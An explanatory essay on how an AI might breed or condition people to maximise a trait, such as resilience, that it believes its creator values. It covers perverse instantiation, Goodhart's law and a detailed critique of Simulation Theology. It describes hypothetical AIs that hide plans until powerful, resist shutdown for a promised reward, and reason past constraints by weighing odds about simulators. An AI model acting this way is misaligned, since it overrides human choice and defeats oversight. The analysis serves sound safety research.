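# Optimising people for a trait their creator is thought to value

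## What it means to optimise people for a trait

An artificial intelligence (AI) optimises people for a trait when it treats the trait as a quantity and tries to increase it by changing people or deciding which people will exist. No one has built a system that sets out to do this to a whole population. The scenario comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend.

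Suppose an AI concludes that its creator wants people to be resilient. It can't observe resilience directly, so it counts the days a person takes to return to their usual mood, sleep and work after losing a job or a parent. The AI then reduces that number as far as it can.

Say the average recovery takes sixty days at the start. Some of what the AI does first would look like good social policy. Sick pay, decent medicine and company for the bereaved might bring the average down to forty-five. But it could go lower. People who never grow attached to anyone get over a death in an afternoon, and people who have learned that a low mood brings trouble will report a good one. If quick recovery is partly heritable, a population descended only from quick recoverers will recover faster on average than a mixed one. The AI could reach any of these outcomes without malice, just by continuing to look for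 ways to lower the average.

The *target* is what the creator actually values. It may be the kind of strength that lets someone grieve properly and still carry on, or something the AI has never considered. The *proxy* is the trait or score that the AI maximises in place of the target, which here is the recovery score. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely the AI searches for ways to raise the proxy. An AI applies little pressure if it considers only sick pay and counselling and stops at forty-five days, but a great deal if it considers every possible intervention on every living person and aims for zero days. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it.

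*Farming* means that the AI keeps, breeds or genetically alters people so that the population scores higher on the trait, for instance by letting only the fastest recoverers have children. *Conditioning* means that it changes living people's behaviour, beliefs or wants by reward, teaching, persuasion or pressure, for instance by giving a bonus to anyone back at work within a week or teaching children to be ashamed of long grief. Drugs, surgery and brain implants fit neither term neatly, since they alter living people without teaching them anything. They matter here mainly because they are almost the only methods described in the older literature.

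### Whose wish the AI thinks it is serving

The "creator" can be the AI's developers, humanity at large, or a supposed maker of the world. The AI would have a different way of learning what the creator values in each case, and the evidence it could collect gets worse in roughly that order.

Developers can tell an AI what they want, and they also train it. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) describes two common training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to maximise a reward signal based on people's judgements of its output. In constitutional AI, the developers give the model written principles to follow. If a company's principles mention helping users become more resilient, the AI has a stated wish to work from, but it may still learn something else from training. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to the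 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the training data of today's language models fit two lessons equally well, which are to do what helps people and to do what makes people say you are helping. The supplement's view is that current systems are in practice learning to seek the approval. For example, if raters reward conversations that end with the user feeling better, they reward the AI both when users recover and when users only say they have, and the AI can't tell from the ratings which outcome the raters wanted.

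If the creator is humanity, the AI has to infer the wish from what people praise, what they teach their children and whom they admire. It would find plenty of praise for resilience, but also people who admire a widow for mourning twenty years, and very few who have said how much resilience they would trade for how much love. Even an apparently clear wish can be carried out in many ways. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same supplement, lists some ways an AI might act on the phrase "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish with no safeguards, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. Or it might let humanity grow and change while steering the growth towards the AI's own odd preferences, which is close to the subject of this report. The supplement presents these explicitly as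 illustrations, not predictions.

A supposed maker of the world leaves no instructions and answers no questions, so the AI would have to infer the world's purpose from the fact that it exists. Habdank's Simulation Theology, a proposal to give AI a worldview in which the universe is a simulation run to train humanity, names resilience under adversity among the traits the simulator needs. It also holds that no one inside can know the simulator's objective. Other guesses are just as easy to make. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) suggests that an alien civilisation might simulate humanity to work out why it sees no other civilisations, by running many possible ones and counting how they turn out. Such a simulator would have no particular use for resilient people, and an AI that bred them would presumably distort the count. The same paper reports a more basic objection, that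 people inside a simulation cannot guess anything about its maker. That seems too strong to me as a general rule, but about right as a warning against guessing that the maker values one specific trait.

### Perverse instantiation

The worry is older than AI. Stories about genies and King Midas are about wishes granted literally, and *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group, traces the idea's first use for thinking machines to the 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of a "false utopia" that looks desirable in advance but turns out to lack things essential to human flourishing.

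The best-known version came eleven years later. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote one human value and needs a utility function for it, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. He uses happiness as his example but says that justice, freedom or self-development would raise similar issues. Resilience would also fit on that list. He calls the resulting failure *perverse instantiation*, in which the AI satisfies its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it.

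John Danaher describes the standard case in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. The AI finds it more efficient to paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile. The programmers then forbid direct interference with the muscles, but this rules out only the method they had thought of, and the AI instead stimulates the part of the brain that controls the muscles. If they change the goal to making people happy, the AI puts electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

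Bostrom argues that so clever a machine might know what its programmers meant, but would still have the goal they wrote down and would care about their meaning only so far as that helped it pursue the goal. The AI in the resilience example does care what its creator wants, but is mistaken about it. The two AIs could look identical from the outside for a long time. New evidence about the creator's wishes would give the mistaken AI a reason to stop, whereas the indifferent one would have no reason to change its behaviour, except perhaps to hide.

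Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that nobody could write a complex goal into a machine in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. An advanced AI would therefore have to learn its final goals by reasoning about them, and Petersen thinks this leaves room for ethics. The claim about learning has held up well, since developers now shape language models largely by training. The hopeful conclusion about ethics is harder to accept, because a system that learns its goals can learn the wrong ones.

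### What has to go wrong

The failure occurs only when the AI has a wrong or partial objective, is confident in that objective, and has power over people, and nobody can effectively correct the AI.

An AI can go wrong by capturing only some of what its creator values. The creator in the example may really value resilience, along with forty other things that the AI left out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Danaher quotes, compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which does not reach somebody who is 90% similar to him. He also describes a future that contains everything people value except novelty, and so repeats one excellent day forever. If the creator wanted only fast recovery, the AI would have made no mistake about its creator. The outcome might still be horrible, but the fault would lie in what the creator wanted.

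Confidence is a slipperier condition. Petersen describes a design, which Bostrom took from earlier work, in which the AI never settles on one objective. It weighs every candidate by how likely it is to be the right one and acts on the average. Some invented numbers show what this does. Let *p* be the AI's probability that the creator cares only about speed of recovery, and 1 − *p* its probability that the creator wants people to find their own way through. If only speed matters, a breeding programme is worth 100 and ordinary help is worth 70. If finding one's own way matters, breeding is worth 0 and help is worth 60. The AI prefers breeding when

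100*p* > 70*p* + 60(1 − *p*),

which works out to *p* above two thirds. So an AI that is only 60% sure goes on offering ordinary help. But raise the value of breeding from 100 to 1,000, on the grounds that the AI could breed a very large population, and the threshold falls to about 6%. "Confident", then, means confident enough for the guess to win the decision, and when the imagined gain is big enough that may not be very confident at all. (Petersen also notes that the design is hopelessly expensive to compute, and that no one knows how to specify the standard by which the AI would judge its candidates.)

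How much an AI can change people depends on its power. A system that can only write messages may nag people about their grief, and most of them will ignore it, but one that controls clinics, schools, wages or fertility treatment could do far more. Its power also affects when people find out what its goal leads to. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it delights the sponsor by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is capable enough, it implants electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Its goal never changed, so the years of good behaviour were poor evidence about that goal. An AI that raises recovery scores with sick pay may be at a similar early stage, and the scores alone won't show whether it is.

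Effective correction would stop the failure even if all its other conditions were met. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats an AI's willingness to let humans fix their mistakes as much more important than a perfect statement of what humans mean, and expects that willingness to be hard to preserve as capabilities grow. Bostrom's sponsor cannot correct the AI, because it can hide its plan until it is powerful enough to defeat any attempt to stop it. In the resilience example, correction is also harder because it usually starts with someone complaining, and the AI is producing people who quickly get over things, including what the AI does to them.

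### Keeping people instead of removing them

In better-known accounts of AI catastrophe, people die because they are in the way. Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) quotes Bostrom on an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might get rid of humans because they could switch it off, and because it could use the atoms in their bodies. The goal doesn't involve people, so their deaths would be a side effect. *Superintelligence* has a separate term, *infrastructure profusion*, for an AI that turns most of the available resources into equipment for its goal at humanity's expense.

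An AI that maximises people's resilience needs them alive, perhaps in enormous numbers, and always has a reason to change them. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of the same supplement, gives the clearest example. It imagines an AI that values symmetry and, by an odd definition, counts humans as highly symmetrical. The AI would have no reason to leave the present population as it is, because it could get more symmetry by cloning the most symmetrical person alive or by engineering better ones. It would probably store them in whatever way used the fewest resources. Farmers have bred and housed hens in much the same way to get eggs.

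That page argues that this is unlikely to happen because humans are almost never the best means to anything, so an AI that valued symmetry, truth or beauty would replace people with something more efficient. The argument is strong against goals that people merely happen to serve. It is weaker when the goal mentions people, as "make people resilient" does, because the AI cannot replace them without abandoning the goal.

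The AI can, however, stretch the definition of "person". Petersen cites Yudkowsky's remark that an AI told to maximise smiles could tile its surroundings with tiny molecular smiley faces. Petersen also asks whether staples count as paperclips, and a similar question applies to what counts as a person. If the AI's definition includes something simpler than a human being, which suffers no setbacks because it has no plans, the highest-scoring population may contain nobody its creator would recognise as a person.

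## Simulation Theology and the claim that controlled lives are useless to a creator

An AI that believes it serves the world's creator has almost no evidence about what that creator wants. Several writers have nonetheless tried to work out how anyone who might be living in a simulation should behave. In their arguments, the creator is the supposed being who runs the simulation. Josef Habdank concludes that an AI should leave people free, because farmed or coerced lives would be worthless to that creator.

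### Guessing what a simulator would reward

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes ways to control an AI through incentives. In one, which he calls *anthropic capture*, an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation might try to behave in whatever way its simulators would reward. This makes the AI safer only if it is right about what they reward.

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, had already asked what people should do in the same position. He argued that a sensible decision is a weighted average over all the worlds you might be living in, so even a small chance of being simulated should shift your choices a little. He looked at the simulations people make now to guess the simulators' motives. He thought some future simulations would serve research, but perhaps the vast majority would be entertainment. He concluded that, all else equal, you should care less about others, live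 more for today, be entertaining and keep the famous people around you happy. He imagined a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, built for one visitor from the future and planned to last a single night. A simulated guest who wanted to live longer would try to stop the visitor from leaving, and would have less reason to help the poor in Ethiopia because the simulation would not include Ethiopia.

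Hanson was advising individuals. A powerful AI that applied his advice to everyone else would try to maximise how dramatic people are, a very different trait from resilience. His list of dramatic qualities includes violent, pathetic and heroic, and he suggests that even martyrdom might benefit the martyr if it made a story worth simulating again. The AI might also conclude that most people are extras whose inner lives are not simulated.

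In a mailing-list post in March 2001, Hanson answered an early objection from Hal Finney, who had counted 21 "if"s in the essay and complained that everything depended on what the people running the simulation wanted. Two days later Hanson answered Mark Walker, who had written that if the experimenters want to watch people who don't know they are simulated, those people ought to act as if they are not simulated. A different motive can therefore reverse the essay's advice as well as make it less certain.

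The same disagreement arose in an online dispute about whether a superintelligent AI would spare humanity. If the AI enclosed the sun to collect its energy, it would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total by leaving a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth. One participant argued that the AI should leave the gap if it saw even a slightly larger chance that somebody was testing, in a simulation, whether it would spare its creators. An opponent replied that the AI should also count simulations that test for something else. These might be run by a stronger AI looking for the best way to get rid of humanity, or by a games company picking its most effective opponent. The AI's choice would then depend on whether the simulations that reward mercy outweigh, in total, those that reward killing. Neither side could show whether they do, and the first participant ended up claiming only that nobody knows.

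The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the opposing side. Most of its page *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* concerns a different plan, in which developers train an AI inside nested simulations so that it never feels sure it has reached the real world. The page argues that a capable AI would see through this, partly because the real world is big and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist. It allows that a superintelligence might still wonder about simulators beyond physics, but argues that there is no particular reason why they would favour AIs that treat people well, since an alien might just as easily be upset if the AI *didn't* kill the humans.

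Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, is more hopeful. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, who could include simulators. He admits that people often don't know what these beings would want, but expects a superintelligence to be better at finding out. The forum post *what can we say about the cosmic host* raises the reasonable question of whether anyone can say anything concrete about such a host or whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable.

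One of Bostrom's examples applies to breeding or training people for a trait. Parents hope their child will take over the family farm, and they could legally inject a serum that guarantees it. They might choose not to, out of respect for the child's autonomy, and keep hoping. If a helpful AI then injects the child for them, it is right about what the parents want but has still spoiled it. So even if an AI correctly guessed which trait a simulator values, it wouldn't follow that the AI may produce that trait.

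### Humanity as a policy in training

Habdank's Simulation Theology gives the simulator a specific reason to care about people, based on an analogy with robotics. Engineers often train robots in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots share one neural network, with small add-ons called adapters to suit different bodies. The network acts as a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Each attempt at a task is a *rollout*, which yields a *gradient*, a direction in which to adjust the network to improve its performance. Once the network works well enough, the engineers put it into a physical robot.

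Habdank supposes that our universe is a training run of this sort. Humanity's collective mind, which he calls Humanity's Master Network, is the policy, and each human life is one rollout. In his account, the simulator wants agents for missions too distant for it to communicate with them. Habdank compares these agents to self-replicating interstellar probes, which would have to make their own decisions in unforeseen places while staying committed to the mission. He therefore thinks the run exists to develop resilience under adversity, devotion despite isolation, and the ability to make meaningful choices under uncertainty.

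In Simulation Theology, the simulator uses computing power to run the simulation and gets trained minds in return. If humanity stopped developing, the simulation would produce no more of them, so the simulator would shut it down, along with any AI inside, and use the resources elsewhere. The AI couldn't replace humanity, because it arose within the simulation and its experience can't update the Master Network. An AI that wants to survive therefore has a reason to look after people even when nobody on Earth is watching. Habdank models this idea on research suggesting that belief in an all-seeing god restrains some people with psychopathic traits.

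He says brain implants that override people's decisions would corrupt the run, as would immersive virtual worlds and endless entertainment, because they take away the free choices that the simulator learns from. He adds that "human farming", in which people live repetitive lives, would also corrupt it by producing nearly identical gradients with little training value.

The proposal is a single-author preprint by Habdank, who works for the technology company DXC and intended it for the journal *AI and Ethics*. It reports no experiment. In the October 2026 text, he says that nobody has trained Simulation Theology into a model and that every claim about its effect on behaviour is a hypothesis.

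Habdank also guesses the simulator's purpose as Hanson did, by starting from the simulations people make today. Hanson thought of films and role-playing and guessed that the simulator wants entertainment, while Habdank thought of robotics labs and guessed that it wants devoted explorers. Engineers do run huge simulations to train robots, so Habdank's guess has some basis, but people also run an enormous number of video games. Habdank asks only that a worldview contradict no observed fact and that the AI treat its central premise as an open question. This standard is honest but very permissive, and Hanson's entertainment-loving simulator would also meet it.

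### From the February version to the October text

In the February 2026 version, Habdank suggested that if an AI helped humanity achieve the simulator's goals, the simulator might give the simulation run more computing resources and let the AI grow. He had dropped this suggestion by October. He now argues that promising a reward would mean claiming to know the simulator's intentions, which nobody does. The promise would also encourage the pursuit of power and give the AI a reason to resist shutdown until it had received the reward.

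It was right to cut the offer of more computing power in exchange for better people, because it would have given an AI a reason to push the trait as far as it could. The October text keeps some of that incentive, though. Habdank still says that a run with a flourishing humanity is the one worth continuing, and that contributing to human flourishing is therefore the AI's best course for its own future. If an AI estimates that a more resilient population would raise the chance of the run continuing from 90% to 95%, the reward of survival gives it a reason to make people more resilient, even without a promise of more computing power.

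The October text adds that an AI can't satisfy the need for variety by engineering it. The February list did not rule out engineered variety, so an AI that had read only that farming produces uniform data might have kept people in ten thousand designed kinds of life instead of one.

In February, Habdank called the resulting alignment "unbreakable", which no evidence supported. By October, he had listed nine ways the idea could fail.

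### What a forced choice cannot teach

The October text makes the claim about useless lives more technical by treating the run as on-policy training, in which a system learns only from actions that it chose itself. Standard reinforcement learning has a formula for this, usually called the policy gradient:

∇*J* = E[*R* × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)]

Here *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, *R* is the resulting score, and *J* is the average score that training tries to raise. The term ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*) is the direction in which to adjust the network to make that action more likely, and weighting it by *R* gives good results more influence than poor ones. E is an average, and the formula is correct only if that average is over actions the policy itself chose. For a whole life, you add up the terms for all its choices.

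A woman whose project has failed twice can accept a comfortable job (A) or try a third time (B). Left alone, she would choose A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. An AI that has worked out that A is safer always makes her choose it.

To keep the arithmetic small, let the network have a single setting *θ*, with the probability of B equal to 1/(1 + *e*^−*θ*). At *θ* ≈ 0.85 that probability is 0.7. The slope of the log-probability is then 0.3 for B and −0.7 for A, so a positive result moves the network towards B and a negative one towards A. If people in her position choose freely, the average signal is

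0.7 × 0.3 × *R*(B) + 0.3 × (−0.7) × *R*(A) = 0.21 × [*R*(B) − *R*(A)].

The simulator learns which choice was better and by how much. For example, if A scores 1 and B scores 3, the signal is 0.42, which moves the network towards trying again.

When the AI forces everyone into A, only A's score appears, and the raw average is −0.7. The network moves towards the comfortable job only because that job scored above zero. This is worse than learning nothing, since B was the better choice.

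A simulator that knew about the interference could try to correct for it. The usual method is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each result by the action's probability under free choice divided by its probability under the controller. For A, the weight is 0.3/1 = 0.3, and the signal becomes 0.3 × (−0.7) × 1 = −0.21, which is A's part of the correct answer. For B, the weight would be 0.7/0, which is undefined, and there is no result to weight because the controller never chooses B.

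A better weighting cannot fix this. If B would have led to disaster and scored −3, the correct signal would be −0.84 instead of 0.42, and the network should move in the opposite direction. But the records of the forced lives are the same in both cases, so any calculation based on those records alone must give the same answer.

| What the simulator has | Signal if B would score 3 | Signal if B would score −3 |
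|---|---|---|
| Free choices | 0.42 | −0.84 |
| A always forced, no correction | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| A always forced, reweighted | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| A forced 99% of the time, reweighted | 0.42 | −0.84 |

The last row shows how much the claim depends on the word "always". If the AI slips at random and lets 1% of people take B, each of those lives gets a weight of 70, and the average is right again but very noisy. With B scoring 3, the simulator would need about 74 times as many lives for the same precision. Weights also multiply along a life, so somebody who slipped past the controller twice would get a weight of 4,900. Imperfectly controlled lives are therefore still useful, but the simulator needs many more of them. How much that matters depends on how many it can run, which nobody knows.

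The data argument is also limited because it protects humanity as a whole but gives very little protection to any particular person. A simulator that sees everything could discard the controlled lives and learn from the rest, so it would lose almost nothing by controlling one person among eight billion.

### Identical lives

Uniformity raises a separate problem, even if everyone chooses freely. Many training methods evaluate an attempt by comparing it with similar attempts. In one version, common in training language models, the system attempts the same task several times. The *group-relative advantage* of each attempt is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). This advantage replaces *R* in the formula.

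Suppose four people face the same hardship and score 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The training makes the network more like the last person and less like the first. Now suppose an AI has bred and raised four people to handle hardship in the same excellent way. They all score 8, so every advantage is zero and the simulator's network doesn't change, however high the shared score is. (The standard deviation is also zero, and engineers usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it.)

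This result supports Habdank's claim about farming, but the update is zero because the scores are identical, whether or not the lives are. Four very different people who all score 8 would also produce no update. Almost identical scores, however, don't produce an almost zero update. With scores of 7.9, 8, 8 and 8.1, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, because dividing by a tiny spread magnifies tiny differences. The simulator would then be training heavily on what may well be noise.

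The choice of comparison matters even more. A simulator that compared every life with a fixed standard of 5 would give each of the four lives scoring 8 an advantage of 3, and could learn from all of them. In the February version, Habdank also has the simulator run many parallel universes and discard the poor ones. If it compared universes with each other, a world full of people scoring 8 might rank as the best. An AI that believed this would have a reason to breed people for high scores, so a worldview that includes the parallel universes needs another argument to rule that out.

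### Learning from somebody else's actions

Plenty of machine learning is *off-policy*, meaning that a system can learn from records of what happened after an action regardless of who chose it. An older version of the system or a human operator may have chosen it. The records still have to include option B, which total control would keep out of them. Under partial control, though, an off-policy learner can make good use of actions it would never have taken itself.

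*Imitation learning* is a bigger problem for the argument. The learner watches a demonstrator and adjusts itself to become more likely to take the same actions. Suppose the simulator trained humanity this way, with the AI as the demonstrator. Each forced A would make the network more likely to choose A, until it did so without being forced. Controlled lives would then be exactly the training data the simulator needed. Robot engineers use imitation learning, and Habdank's reference list includes a paper on adapters for it.

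So the conclusion holds only if the simulator learns from people's own choices. There is some reason to assume it does. A network that has only copied a demonstrator tends to do badly once a small mistake puts it in a situation the demonstrator never faced, and a lone interstellar probe would constantly be in such situations. A simulator that already had a good enough demonstrator could also send it instead of training anything. If the simulator wants independent agents, on-policy training is a sensible way to get them. But the AI would be inferring the method from a goal that is itself a guess.

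Even if the assumption is true, it only counts against controlling people's actions directly. An implant that moves a person's hand replaces that person's action, so the data no longer come from the policy. A prisoner still chooses whether to share his bread or inform on his cellmate, and those choices are valid on-policy data about how people behave in prison. An AI that wanted resilience under adversity might consider them unusually good data. People whom an AI has bred or trained with rewards also choose for themselves, with the genes and incentives that the AI arranged. An argument against farming people therefore has to rest mostly on the loss of variety.

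### Selecting people for ability

Habdank makes this kind of argument against eugenics, and it is a stronger objection to breeding than any argument about forced choices. Real robots differ from their designs because parts vary in manufacture and wear out in use, and simulations rarely capture these differences. Engineers commonly vary physical properties such as mass during training so that the network learns behaviour that works across the whole range. Humanity's network might likewise end up in bodies unlike ours. It would need experience from people at every level of ability, and a population selected for high ability would leave it unprepared for a body or situation with fewer resources. He adds that Simulation Theology gives no grounds for valuing people's lives less because they have fewer abilities.

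In the resilience example, breeding only from people who recover quickly would remove nearly all the data on how people cope when they recover slowly. If the real missions sometimes produced slow recovery, the network would never have been trained for it. This argument works even if the bred people choose freely, unlike the argument from forced choices.

But the robotics analogy doesn't support Habdank's other claim, that variety can't be engineered. Engineers do engineer variety when they change the masses, because they deliberately pick a range and sample from it. An AI that took the comparison seriously might conclude that the present human population is too narrow, and start breeding for the extremes. If it must not do this, the reason must be that only the simulator may choose the range, since the analogy rules out the objection that designed variety makes bad training data.

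### The wanted traits and the authority limit

Habdank names the traits that the simulator wants, which gives the AI a proxy to optimise. An AI that accepts Simulation Theology has a personal stake in humanity's success, and it could use resilience, devotion or choice under uncertainty as the proxy. It could count the days people take to recover, or their acts of devotion. It could also notice that people can show resilience only if they face some adversity.

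His defence is a rule he calls the *authority limit*. Under this rule, no one inside the simulation can know what serves the run beyond the general direction of its objective, and only the simulator may impose consequences. An AI that acts on its own estimate of what serves the run, or of what consequences to impose, is therefore claiming authority it doesn't have. When in doubt, it should defer to humans. Under the same rule, apparent messages from the simulator may change how far the AI believes the theory, but they may never authorise something it wouldn't otherwise do.

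Three of the nine failure modes in the October text are versions of the failure this report covers. In one, the AI treats suffering as useful data and so allows or causes it. Habdank answers that the simulator may permit hardship, but the AI may neither add to it nor withhold relief for that reason. Harm the AI can see takes precedence over a training value it can't know. The AI in the resilience example could therefore offer sick pay, but could never cut it to toughen people up.

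The AI might also engineer variety by arranging for people to live differently from one another. Habdank's response relies on his definition of flourishing as a set of conditions for the AI to protect, rather than a state for it to maximise. Under these conditions, people choose freely, form their own commitments, develop their own abilities and decide for themselves what a good life contains. He argues similarly that devotion produced by pressure lasts only as long as the pressure, so the simulator couldn't use it.

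Or the AI might act on the simulator's behalf, as an enforcer that judges which lives or groups serve the simulation's purpose. This is the most dangerous of the three, because a powerful and sincere believer could do it in good conscience. The authority limit forbids it outright. Habdank holds himself to the same limit and says he can't speak for the simulator in his paper.

### Whether the AI can know the prohibitions

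According to the rule, the AI can't know the simulator's objective, but Habdank also tells the AI that coercion, manipulation and uniformity would ruin the run. An AI might fairly ask how anyone could know that without knowing the objective.

You can know how to spoil something without knowing what it is for. A nurse in a drug trial may not know what the drug is supposed to treat, but she still knows that swapping the patients' pills will wreck the results. Similarly, an AI might know that tampering with people's choices damages a training run without knowing what the run is meant to produce.

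The nurse knows that she is in a trial, but the AI has to assume that it is in a training run, that the training is on-policy and that the simulator compares lives in a way that penalises uniformity. Its evidence for all this is the analogy with robotics, which is also its evidence that the simulator wants resilient people. If the analogy is strong enough to establish the prohibitions, it is hard to see why it should be too weak to establish the traits, so the authority limit seems rather convenient as a claim about what the AI can know.

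It works better as a rule about what the AI may do. Habdank says that a hypothesis about the simulator can never justify an action, and that Simulation Theology requires only restraint that ordinary ethics already requires. The AI may then treat a shaky guess as one more reason to leave people alone, but not as a reason to breed them. This asymmetry makes sense because, if the guess is wrong, an AI that held back has lost little, while one that spent a century breeding people can't give them back the lives they would have had. The prohibitions also no longer depend on the robotics analogy, because ordinary ethics forbids farming people whether or not anyone is running a simulation.

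The AI's motive is still its own survival, so it may weigh the risk of harming people against the gain. Habdank writes the condition for deterrence as *pqL* > *G*. On the natural reading, *pq* is the chance that harming people costs the AI its existence, *L* is the size of that loss and *G* is what the AI would gain by the harm. A large enough *L* can deter the AI even if the chance is small. But the same arithmetic works for any simulator the AI can think of, which was also the problem in the online dispute about mercy. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that its simulator will end the run if it breeds people, and a two in a thousand chance that its simulator will end the run if it doesn't. If the loss is the same either way, the AI should start breeding people.

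An AI could therefore reason its way past the authority limit if it treats the limit as one more belief to weigh, but not if it treats it as a fixed constraint on action. Habdank evidently wants a fixed constraint, since he calls respect for human choice the overriding one. So the reply probably holds if the constraint is firmly in place, but then it isn't clear what the theology adds. An AI that reliably refused to override people's choices would be safe from this failure without any opinion about simulators, and an AI that didn't reliably refuse might be worse off for having a list of traits that its maker wants.

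Habdank sees the first half of this problem and proposes a test for it. He would compare nine versions of the same model, including one taught the full worldview and one taught the same commitments as plain rules, without the simulation. If the plain rules worked as well, he says, developers should prefer them. His main measures are whether a model behaves the same when it thinks nobody is watching, how often it acts covertly and whether it accepts shutdown. These would miss an AI that openly proposed a breeding programme, explained its reasons truthfully and agreed to be switched off if people objected. Checks for the failure modes appear only among his secondary measures. A more direct test would put the full-worldview model and the plain-rules model in charge of a simulated population and count how often each tries to improve the people in it.

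## How maximising a measure separates it from what it stands for

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control events. The recovery score in the resilience example relies on such a pattern. Among people whom nobody is trying to change, those who recover soonest after a loss are probably more resilient on the whole. An AI that maximises the score depends on this pattern but also weakens it.

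In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish at least four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They add that the damage depends on how powerfully the proxy is optimised, which is why they think the law matters so much for AI. The same reasoning applies whether the creator is a company, humanity or a simulator, because it requires only a target and a proxy. Here, a higher score means a faster recovery.

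### Four ways a good measure can fail

People can recover quickly for reasons other than resilience. A widow may recover quickly because her employer is generous, or score well because she happened to sleep well in the week the researchers called. These other influences lead to *regressional* Goodhart, which occurs whenever the proxy and the target are imperfectly correlated. If the score and resilience both follow a bell curve, their correlation might be 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. If an AI then picks the top 1 in 1,000 people by score, they average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the score but only 0.6 × 3.4, or about 2.0, on resilience. The rest of their lead on the score comes from other factors, such as luck and generous employers.

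The AI gets resilient people, but they are less resilient than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone, treats this as the easiest form of the problem to correct, because anyone who knows the correlation can lower the scores to match. This makes the forecast more accurate, but the AI still chooses the same people because their ranking doesn't change. The most resilient 1 in 1,000 people average only about 2.0 on the score, so the AI passes over most of them.

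*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the AI pushes the score outside the range in which it used to track the target. Between thirty and ninety days, a quicker recovery may well be a sign of resilience, but recovery in half a day is more likely a sign that the dead person didn't matter much to the mourner. Hardly anyone recovers that quickly, so the AI has almost no data on such people, and if it extends the trend it found in everybody else, it will rate them the most resilient. The relationship between score and target can change sharply at the extreme, which makes this form harder to anticipate than the regressional one.

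A score and a target can also be correlated without either causing the other. Close friends might get a man back to work sooner and also make him more resilient. If the AI orders everyone back to work on the third day, scores go up, but nobody gains the friendships that might have made them more resilient. This is called *causal* Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a system that learns to reward length will get longer answers that are no better.

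The *adversarial* form occurs only when somebody wants a high score for its own sake, so people who measure rocks don't face it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes adversaries who try to game the proxy, though in the resilience example they might be people afraid to admit to a low mood. A clinic paid by results may also sign patients off early.

One policy can separate a measure from what it stands for in all four ways. A bonus for anyone who returns to work within a week of a bereavement would go partly to people who were lucky and partly to people who weren't attached to anyone. It would also bring back people who are still grieving and only need the money, and it would give everyone a financial incentive to lie.

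### Rare but enormous errors

If scores and resilience both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.6, stricter selection by score always raises average resilience. The top 1 in a million by score would average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean on resilience, compared with 2.0 for the top 1 in 1,000. The gains may not continue if the errors in the score follow a different distribution.

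Suppose a score is exactly right for 999 people in 1,000, but a faulty record adds ten standard deviations to the remaining person's score. The score's correlation with resilience is about 0.95, far better than 0.6. If the AI selects the top 1 in 100 by score, their resilience averages about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If it selects ten times more strictly, taking only the top 1 in 1,000, nearly all of them have faulty records and their average resilience is about the same as everyone else's.

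Every error in that example is the same size. If the AI selected even harder, it would start to pick the most resilient of the people with faulty records, and the average would rise again. With a *heavy-tailed* error there is always a bigger one further out. Formally, an error *X* is heavy-tailed if

e^(*tx*) × Pr(*X* > *x*) → ∞ as *x* → ∞, for every *t* > 0,

which means that very large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a proxy equal to the true value *V* plus an error *X*, and selected only cases where the proxy exceeds some threshold. They proved that if *X* is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense), *V* has a sufficiently lighter tail and the two are independent, then the average *V* of the selected cases falls back to the population average as the threshold rises. If the error is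 independent and light-tailed enough, and *V* has no upper limit, the average *V* rises without limit instead.

They call the bad case catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, because in their model the optimiser gains nothing, but nobody has to end up worse off.

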